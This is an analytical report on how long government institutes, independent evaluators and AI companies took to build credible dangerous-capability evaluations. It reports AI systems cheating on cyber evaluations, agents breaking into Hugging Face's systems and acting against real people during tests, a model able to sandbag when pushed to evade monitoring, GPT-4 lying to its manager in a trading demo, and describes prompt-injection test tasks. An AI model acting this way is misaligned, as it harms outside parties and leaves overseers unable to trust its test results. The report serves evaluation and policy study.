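# How long it takes to build credible dangerous-capability evaluation capacity

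## What makes a dangerous-capability evaluation credible?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something that would enable severe harm. These evaluations usually cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that act outside human control. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models run them on their own products, as do third-party evaluators, which test models they did not develop. Some third-party evaluators are non-profits, such as METR, and others belong to governments. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which began testing in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has CAISSI, earlier called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI.

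Companies and governments use the results of dangerous-capability evaluations to decide whether a model may go on sale, who gets access to it and what protections it needs. A test that misses a real danger can do more damage than no test, because people act on the result. How much trust a result deserves depends on the series of choices that produced the score.

### From threat model to decision

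In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do with Astra, an unreleased model that looked unusually good at hacking.

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its threat models from an actor, a method of attack and a target. In its main example, a technically minded person with no security expertise uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, also requires a threat model for each area of risk.

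The threat model leads to a capability threshold: a level of ability, fixed in advance, that triggers extra safeguards or other action. OpenAI has two. As the company explained in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. In cybersecurity a model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

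- It finds zero-days (flaws that a software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and builds working attacks on them, with no human help.
- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Testers cannot try this out on real power stations, so they use stand-in tasks. An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks, with scoring rules, that is run on many models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a suite that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score is an extreme case of saturation, the point at which models score too high for a suite to measure their limits. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that Astra's training data might have included the answers.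 The company therefore built a second suite from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. Human experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that took over the host computer once the browser opened a single file.

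Testers normally run such tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep attacks inside the test. They also have to get the model to do its best, a process called elicitation that covers prompting, tools and further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. Safeguards also affect the score, since a model that refuses to hack scores low whatever its skill. OpenAI's published benchmark results for Astra come from the configuration meant for defensive security work, not the one ordinary customers get.

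A score also needs a point of comparison, often a human baseline, which is how people perform on the same task. Goemans and colleagues would set the pass mark by what a non-expert and a "cybersecurity apprentice" could each do with only internet search. An uplift study goes further and compares what people achieve with and without help from AI. The AI Security Institute's 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes such studies as a way to learn what level of ability should cause concern, after which cheaper automated tests can track it. For Astra, the comparison with people mattered less because the Critical threshold describes what a model does unaided.

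On 7 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. Two days later it released the model, with the most advanced cyber functions open at first only to a small group of testers. By then the argument for release rested on safeguards, not on Astra being too weak to do harm. For instance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

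### Why a failed test proves so little

OpenAI's conclusion about Astra was fairly easy to reach because the model passed its tests. If it had failed, OpenAI would have found it much harder to draw a conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. When a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much. When it fails, they know only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that number of tries. They have no principled way to tell whether the model could have done better. It might succeed with further training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with it.

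On a suite of cyber tests called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of memory flaw. When Project Naptime gave it a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The first figure had therefore understated the model's ability on this test by a factor of 14 to 20.

Repeating a test does not show how a model would perform with a scaffold that nobody tried. Suppose a model fails 12 attempts out of 12. If its true chance of success on each independent attempt is p, the chance of 12 straight failures is (1 − p)¹². That falls to 5% when p is about 0.22, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 22%. With 300 straight failures, the limit drops to about 1%. Both limits apply only to the scaffold and task used in the test.

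Ruling out a dangerous capability is harder than demonstrating one. A team needs only one method that works to demonstrate the capability, and finding it can take just days. To rule the capability out, the team has to cover the methods a determined attacker might use, including some that people will invent after the model goes on sale. That work has no natural end, so the team has to decide where to stop and then defend the decision.

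Successes need checking as well, partly because a model can cheat by exploiting flaws or breaking task rules to raise its score instead of solving the task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI later built decoy tests from the hardest tasks in that evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of them, while Astra did so in none.

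Testers make mistakes too. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, including 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that a setup error had given that model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The result still shows a large jump in ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, but it is weaker evidence that the model could break into a company with alert defenders. Flaws like these are manageable because a tester can read the logs, repair the setup and run the test again. A scaffold that nobody thought of is harder to catch because it leaves no trace in the logs.

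Barnett and Thiergart make an exception to this pessimism, in principle, for misuse by people. Testers then only need to draw out a model's abilities better than attackers can, rather than find everything it could ever do. They can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them, and it may not hold against a hostile state even if the weights stay private. In practice, though, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely in late 2024 that existing evaluations were missing important routes to harm or failing to draw out what models could do.

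A model acting on its own might use abilities that its testers never found. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitoring. This is not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it makes a low score from such a model less reliable.

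Goemans and colleagues are more hopeful than Barnett and Thiergart about ruling out dangerous capabilities. They want testers to keep improving prompts, scaffolds and training on practice tasks until more effort brings little gain, to give outsiders the transcripts, and to set the threshold low enough to leave a margin for what they missed. Part of the disagreement is over what "ruling out" means. Barnett and Thiergart are right that testers cannot prove, on any budget, that nobody will ever get more out of the model. But an organisation can work towards having good reason to think, at least for misuse, that a stated kind of attacker will not get much further than a well-equipped test team did. This weaker meaning is the useful one for estimating how long the work takes.

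### Safety cases and certification

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It tries to explain why anyone should feel safe, which even a good test result does not do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues breaks down the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims, until each is specific enough to test. These include claims that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the pass mark fits the threat model and that the testers tried hard enough. The template also lists ways each step could fail, such as a company choosing tasks that its model happens to be bad at. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety, but it does let critics see which step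 to challenge.

In its 2024 post, the AI Security Institute judged that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a model as safe. It also admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out anything close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) appears not to have revised that judgment. Its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) described an international network of government testers that had refocused on strengthening the science behind evaluations, which suggests that the members did not think the science was finished. In late November, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times,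 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Their statement is about methods for making AI safe and only indirectly about tests, but it suggests that the institute did not feel ready to certify systems.

AISI also lacks the authority to compel companies to hand over their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AISI is not a regulator and counts the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

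### Four levels of capacity

If certification is out of reach, "credible" has to mean something more modest and be a matter of degree. This report compares organisations using its own scale, shown below, which is not an industry standard. Each level has a sign that an outsider can look for.

| Level | What the organisation can do | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First result | Test one model for one dangerous capability | A published score or finding, with some account of the task |
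| 2. Repeatable testing | Test new models as they arrive and compare them | Results for several successive models, on the same tasks or on tasks with an explained link |
| 3. Ruling a danger out | Give good reason to think that a model lacks a capability, for a stated threat model | A published negative conclusion, with a threshold fixed beforehand, a relevant baseline and a record of the elicitation effort |
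| 4. Checked conclusions | Have its conclusions survive outside scrutiny | A review by outsiders who saw the underlying evidence and were free to publish their disagreement |

An organisation can be at different levels in different fields. A team that compares models well on hacking may be unable to evaluate them on biology. An organisation can also drop to a lower level as models improve and its test suites saturate. If Barnett and Thiergart are right, Level 3 may be unreachable for evaluations of models acting on their own.

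Time to first result is the time it takes to reach Level 1. Time to credibility is the time it takes to reach Level 3, or Level 4 if other people have to rely on the conclusion. The two are easy to confuse, partly because organisations announce their first results but seldom announce when their negative findings became trustworthy. A newcomer can borrow much of what it needs for a first result, such as Inspect, the evaluation software that AISI built and gives away. Credibility also requires baselines, a tested threat model and practice at elicitation, which are harder to borrow.

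The decision determines which of the two times matters. A government that wants early warning can benefit from Levels 1 and 2, since one sound demonstration is enough to raise the alarm. A law that lets a company release a model because it scored low needs Level 3 from the day it takes effect.

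## How long did government institutes and independent evaluators take to start testing?

AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo Research have the longest public records of any testing organisations outside the AI companies. Apollo is a London group that mainly studies whether models deceive their users or supervisors. All four had tested an unreleased model within about 16 months of starting. They took longer, roughly one and a half to two and a half years, to begin testing new models routinely.

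In the table, figures in brackets are months since the organisation started. Evaluators rarely disclose when a test took place, so "by" marks the latest possible date. METR's figures are ranges because it began at some point in 2022. "Regular testing" corresponds roughly to Level 2.

| Organisation | Start | First technical staff | First test of an unreleased model | First published result | Regular testing |
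|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | June 2023 | From July 2023 (1) | By February 2024 (8) | May 2024 (11) | By November 2024 (17) |
| CAISSI | November 2023 | By April 2024 (5) | By October 2024 (11) | November 2024 (12) | Between December 2024 and May 2026 (13–30) |
| METR | 2022 | 2022 (0) | By March 2023 (3–14) | March 2023 (3–14) | From August 2024 (20–31) |
| Apollo Research | May 2023 | May 2023 (0) | By September 2024 (16) | November 2023 (6) | By April 2025 (23) |

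### AISI: from one researcher to regular testing

AISI grew out of a government taskforce that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, began chairing in June 2023. He recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department had one AI researcher when he joined. The two of them started hiring in July. In November the taskforce gave demonstrations at the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park, and the government made the taskforce a permanent institute. On 5 February 2024, Hogarth announced in the *Third progress report* (2024) that AISI had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release.

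Those eight months depended on developers giving access to unreleased models as well as on hiring. At Bletchley, nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models. The British government had organised that summit, with the prime minister in the chair, and few newcomers could arrange the same. Counting from November 2023, when the taskforce became an institute, would shorten every figure in AISI's row by five months.

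AISI hired about three technical researchers a month up to February 2024 and perhaps slightly fewer after that. The total passed 30 in May, and Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. An academic who had helped set up the team went back to his university after six months, and a research director whom Hogarth had announced in October moved to a looser arrangement.

AISI published its first results in May 2024, from tests it had run in April on publicly available models. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. AISI had tested an unreleased model earlier in the year but did not publish the results. It first published an account of such a test in November 2024, nine months after Hogarth announced that this kind of testing had begun. Using publication dates alone would therefore put the start of that work much too late, and the same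 may be true of other institutes.

*Our First Year*, by AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, reports that by November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models and could run several testing exercises at once. It says the evaluation suites had taken thousands of hours to build. In December 2025, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) put the total at more than 30 models. Unless the total was well above 30, AISI was still testing models at about the same rate as in its first year, a little over one a month, but it was testing them for more things. During 2025 it deepened its suites for hacking, chemistry and biology, built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and tried out ways to catch sandbagging.

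The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* covers its activity up to late October 2026. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring, the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. In July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a separate incident, agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October, more than three years after Hogarth arrived, the institute described security changes to its testing environment and further work that was still unfinished. Evaluators seem to need to rebuild their regular testing as the models change.

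### CAISSI: growth and retreat

The US government announced its institute in November 2023. In April 2024 it named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety, and agreed with Britain that the two countries' institutes would test models together. The US institute published its first result on 19 November 2024, from a joint test with Britain's AISI of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December. The US institute therefore took 12 months to publish a result, about as long as the 11 months AISI took, even though it was working with AISI, which had started earlier.

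In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Testing continued under the new name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed for testing on classified systems. The total is large for a small office, but it is not directly comparable with AISI's, because AISI counted models and one model can go through several evaluations.

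By then the centre was already losing its leaders. In April the administration removed a new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to a letter Representative Ro Khanna (2026) sent to Lutnick in August. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in since.

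Other parts of the government were also taking over some of the work. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, according to Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, said some officials thought the order gave a new group the work the centre was already doing. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the department also removed the May announcement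 from its website without explanation.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. By November the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now had instructions to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

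Outsiders cannot easily tell how much testing ability CAISSI has lost. ABC News mentions departures but gives no staff numbers, and Gizmodo expected the centre to keep evaluating models internally. Despite the pause in publication, CAISSI and AISI published a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model that trailed the leading American models at hacking. Khanna complained that reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, so the centre may have been free to publish on some subjects and not on others. Some people quoted by the Associated Press hoped that moving closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and money.

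The loss of outside scrutiny is much clearer. Two and a half years after its founding, CAISI had completed many evaluations and signed agreements with several leading developers. By about five weeks after it announced them, officials had told it to stop publishing. It may still be working at Level 2, but outsiders can no longer confirm that, and it cannot reach Level 4 while its findings stay inside the government. A law might give the centre some protection. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would write the centre into statute. AISI faces some of the same risk. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the UK government planned to put it on a statutory footing, but it still has no power to compel companies to hand over their models.

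### METR and Apollo: a first result is not a routine

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded before he joined the US government. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led it. On 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-4, ARC Evals published a report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team had examined whether the models could copy themselves to new computers, acquire money and become hard to shut down, and concluded that the versions it tested could not. OpenAI had given the team early versions of GPT-4 but no way to train them further, so the team could not tell how much better the model might have done with more elicitation. On the four-level scale, this was a first result about a model's limits, well short of the evidence needed to rule out a danger.

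The next evaluation that METR lists publicly, of GPT-4o, came out on 7 August 2024, almost 17 months later. In the meantime, ARC Evals had become an independent organisation, taken the name METR and built a larger set of tasks. Reports then became more frequent, with two more by the end of October and nine in 2025. METR was probably the first outside group to test a leading model for dangerous autonomy, but it still needed well over a year to start testing regularly. A quick first test is therefore limited evidence that a group can keep testing.

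METR's reports also began to come out sooner. It published its findings on GPT-4o almost three months after OpenAI launched the model. In 2025 its reports on o3 and GPT-5 came out on launch day, which was possible only because OpenAI had given it access beforehand. Even an evaluator with a good suite can't test unreleased models if developers refuse it access. Of the 15 evaluations on the list, METR carried out 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone could download.

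METR has published only two model evaluations in 2026, after a gap of seven months, but it also carried out broader risk assessments from February to March and again from August to October. This line of work includes its Frontier Risk Report. METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments. Fewer model reports can therefore mean that an organisation has moved on to harder questions.

Apollo's founders announced the group in May 2023. By the Bletchley summit that November, they had a demonstration in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader at a simulated company, traded on inside information and then lied to its manager about why. GPT-4 had been on sale for months, so Apollo did not need early access. Its first known test of an unreleased model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. By the release of o3 in April 2025, Apollo's tests had become a regular part of the reports OpenAI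 publishes with new models.

After its founding, Apollo took five months less than AISI to publish a result, but about twice as long to get access to an unreleased model. For a small team, a well-chosen demonstration on a public model looks like the quickest way to a first result. It is less useful as preparation for regular testing, because the team can choose to test for only the one behaviour it expects to find.

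### Later institutes and the joint tests

Other governments soon followed Britain and the United States. The US commerce secretary launched a network of AI safety institutes in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), and it held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) names ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Members did not necessarily have an institute that could run tests. South Korea's opened six days after the meeting, and Australia did not announce one until a year later.

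The members have learned partly by testing models together. Before the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean staff led a pilot that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described as a proof of concept. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a larger exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In July 2025, the network completed an exercise on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes who did what.

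| Institute | Start | First joint exercise | Months between them | Part in the 2025 exercise on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | February 2024 | February 2025 | 12 | Ran hacking tests |
| Japan | February 2024 | February 2025 | 12 | Translated and graded |
| Singapore | May 2024 | November 2024 | 6 | Led and ran the tests on fraud and data leaks |
| Canada | November 2024 | February 2025 | 3 | Graded, and analysed hacking results |
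| South Korea | November 2024 | February 2025 | 3 | Graded, ran extra tests and analysed hacking results |
| Australia | November 2025 | February 2025 | −9 | Ran hacking tests |

Australia's figure is negative because the country took part in an exercise nine months before it announced an institute. The network's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) explains that Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency. A government with a strong research body can use that body's staff for testing before it founds an institute. The short gaps for Canada and South Korea need more caution, because joining an exercise that someone else designed is much easier than designing one, and in the 2025 exercise Japan, Canada and Kenya did not run any tests themselves. None of these exercises depended on access to an unreleased model, so the dates in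 this table are not comparable with AISI's eight months.

The exercises were better at exposing flaws in testing methods than at measuring danger, which is what the network intended for the exercise on agents. In the part of it that Singapore led, each model received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as a search function. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, while others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the model had to read. Two other AI models judged whether the model had behaved safely, and people then graded the same records.

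The AI judges were unreliable. Seah and colleagues found that one judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. When a task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, they classed the request as harmless. A new institute that uses a model for grading could easily get errors larger than the differences between the models it wants to compare. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other over whether a task was malicious, for example when it involved sending someone's personal data to a doctor.

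Small mistakes in preparation caused a lot of trouble. The judges' first instructions listed only ways for a model to fail, so the judges flagged some successful outcomes as failures and the team had to rewrite the instructions. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that the task relied on, which broke the tool. Even in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Failures like these can make a model look safer than it is, since an agent that cannot use its tools cannot complete a fraud. A few agents also appeared to realise that they were in a simulation, which the team attributed largely to unrealistic tools.

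AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, using 119 practice challenges from two public suites. They changed one setting at a time to measure its effect on the score. Most settings made little difference, and the choice of suite mattered far more. Repeating each task up to about five times reduced the uncertainty, but five more attempts added little. One model used up its allowance of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder suite. Doubling the allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped, because the model was using them on unproductive approaches.

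That last finding did not hold for newer models. In 2026, AISI reported that recent models solve more hacking tasks with larger token allowances, and that raising the usual limits changes how capable a model appears. The 2025 exercise gave newcomers useful practice in checking their assumptions, but an institute that adopted its token limit as a rule would have been underestimating models within a year.

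### Why a newcomer may need longer

The four organisations in the first table are the ones that succeeded. Of the network's ten founding members, only the British and American institutes had published a test of an unreleased model by the end of 2024. An average of their times to first publication, 11 and 12 months, leaves out the other eight. Some of those had other priorities. Japan's institute spent much of its first year writing guidance, and the EU AI Office has a law to enforce. But a government that founds an institute today cannot assume it will be as quick as the British and American ones. The table also omits private groups that ran out of money or never got access to a model, because they never published a first report.

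The record also depends on what organisations choose to announce. Outsiders know about CAISI's 40 evaluations because NIST gave the number in May 2026. If NIST had waited until after the June pause, it might never have published the number, and the centre would look far less productive than it was.

Prior experience probably distorts the comparison more. In January 2024 AISI's staff had 168 years of combined experience in frontier AI, by Hogarth's count. If that covers only the 23 technical researchers, it comes to about seven years each. The total had already reached 150 years by November 2023, five months after the taskforce began work. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as a research director, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Leung had come from OpenAI. METR and CAISI also share part of their history, since Christiano founded METR's parent organisation and later led AI safety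 at the US institute. Their timelines partly reflect the work of the same small group of people, so they are not fully independent evidence. An organisation that cannot recruit from this group would need extra time to train its staff, and none of the four histories shows how much.

Some things have become easier since then. Ilott and Leung recalled that AISI had no playbook to follow when it started. Besides Inspect, a newcomer can now use dozens of ready-made evaluations the institute released in November 2024 and the engineering playbook it published in June 2026. In the 2025 joint exercise, the testers used a version of one hacking suite that CAISSI had prepared. Reusing this work should save months of programming. A newcomer will still have to get access to unreleased models, a step that delayed Apollo, and develop the judgement to notice when a borrowed test has stopped working.

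Models have become harder to test. AISI ran the tests for its first publication in April 2024 and covered four areas of risk within a month. At that time it still described agents as something that might come next, and a tester could ask a model hundreds of questions and mark the answers. Testing agents requires tools, a secure sandbox and someone to read long records of what the agents did. The teams in the 2025 exercise often had to redesign tasks that would have been simple as questions. Since then AISI has had to deal with agents that cheat and, in one case, agents that acted against people outside the test.

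Because models are now more capable, a new team can find real hacking ability in them without much searching, and might publish a first result sooner than AISI did. But ruling out a danger has become harder, because models may cheat, recognise a test or deliberately underperform. The 17 months AISI took to reach regular testing is therefore an optimistic estimate for an organisation starting now, unless it can hire people who have already done this work elsewhere.

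## How long did AI companies take to put their own testing in place?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took about six to twelve months to go from publishing a safety policy to publishing test results for a new model. They took this long even though AI companies avoid two of the delays that slowed the institutes and independent evaluators. The companies need nobody's permission to test an unreleased model, and they already employ many of the people who know how to test one.

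The table measures time from each company's first formal policy or, for companies that started later, from a joint promise that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024.

| Company | Public commitment | First published evaluation of a new model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Own policy, September 2023 | Claude 3, March 2024 | 6 |
| OpenAI | Own policy, December 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8 |
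| Google DeepMind | Own policy, May 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | 11–12 |
| Meta | Seoul, May 2024 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 2 |
| Amazon | Seoul, May 2024 | Nova Premier, July 2025 | 14 |
| xAI | Seoul, May 2024 | Grok 4, August 2025 | 15 |

Counting from a company's promise gives a clear starting date, but the work often began earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both tested models before they published a policy, so their figures are probably too low. The figures also depend on which promise is used. Amazon and Meta had already told the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models for biological and cyber risks. Counting from then, Amazon took 24 months and Meta took 12.

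### Anthropic: 20 months to a danger it could not rule out

Anthropic started in the first half of 2023 with red-teaming, deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Over about six months, the company and outside biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing how much its models could help someone build a biological weapon. *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, published that July, reported that the models could sometimes supply expert-level knowledge and warned that the danger could become real within two or three years. Anthropic withheld the details for safety, so outsiders had no score to compare with the next model's.

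That September the company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. No AI company had published a policy of this kind before, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic promised to test regularly for signs that a model was approaching that level. In March 2024 it published test results for Claude 3 on biology, hacking and the ability to survive and copy itself without human help, and concluded that the model belonged at ASL-2.

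Less than six months after publishing its policy, then, Anthropic was already drawing the kind of negative conclusion that requires Level 3 evidence. The evidence had holes in it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short by October 2024:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy.
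- It ran some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one field, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The missed deadline mattered least, because staff used the extra days to improve their elicitation. The company then lengthened the interval between testing rounds to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

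The missing elicitation techniques are more troubling because both needed few resources and were widely known by 2024. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much. But even with ample funding and full access to its own models, Anthropic had gone a year without making simple elicitation routine, and a newcomer should not expect to be much faster.

Setting the safety margin was harder. Anthropic wanted a margin wide enough that a model could grow about sixfold in scale without crossing a threshold unnoticed. It admitted that its techniques could not predict this with confidence, so it relied on rough estimates. It is not clear that more staff or time would have helped.

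Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It therefore launched the model with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, without having established that the model crossed the threshold. In one uplift study, for example, people using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people who had only the internet.

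The safeguards also took time to build. In October 2024 Anthropic was still developing filters to screen requests and answers, slower monitoring for patterns of abuse, access controls, and a procedure for fixing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. It put the ASL-3 protections into use seven months later. An organisation that waited for a worrying test result before starting this work could face a similar delay.

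Eight days before the launch, Anthropic also changed the standard it had to meet. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic announced the revision openly and described it as minor. Still, a developer that writes its own rules can comply by either improving its security or relaxing the rules, so its compliance is limited evidence of safety.

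### Anthropic's 2026 policy and a threshold that no suite can measure

By early 2026 Anthropic was having similar trouble with another danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for this, but conceded that ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

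The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard if its competitors do not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also explains that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning.

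GovAI preferred this honesty to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The change also makes Level 3 harder to reach, because outsiders cannot check a result against a pass mark that nobody set beforehand, although they can still argue with the company's reasoning.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why setting a pass mark has become so difficult. Under the July policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

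"Double" here means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these multiply "effective" computing power by 3 × 3 = 9 in one year and by 9 × 9 = 81 in two, so a developer would need an 81-fold increase in a single year to double the rate.

No suite of tasks can directly measure how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. The company has to estimate its current pace, work out what the pace would have been without AI, and decide how much of the difference AI explains. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic reported on 9 November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold, then told investors the next day that the company itself had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from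 future models. Zinner thinks these statements can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. If so, testing each new model can't settle whether a developer has crossed this threshold.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

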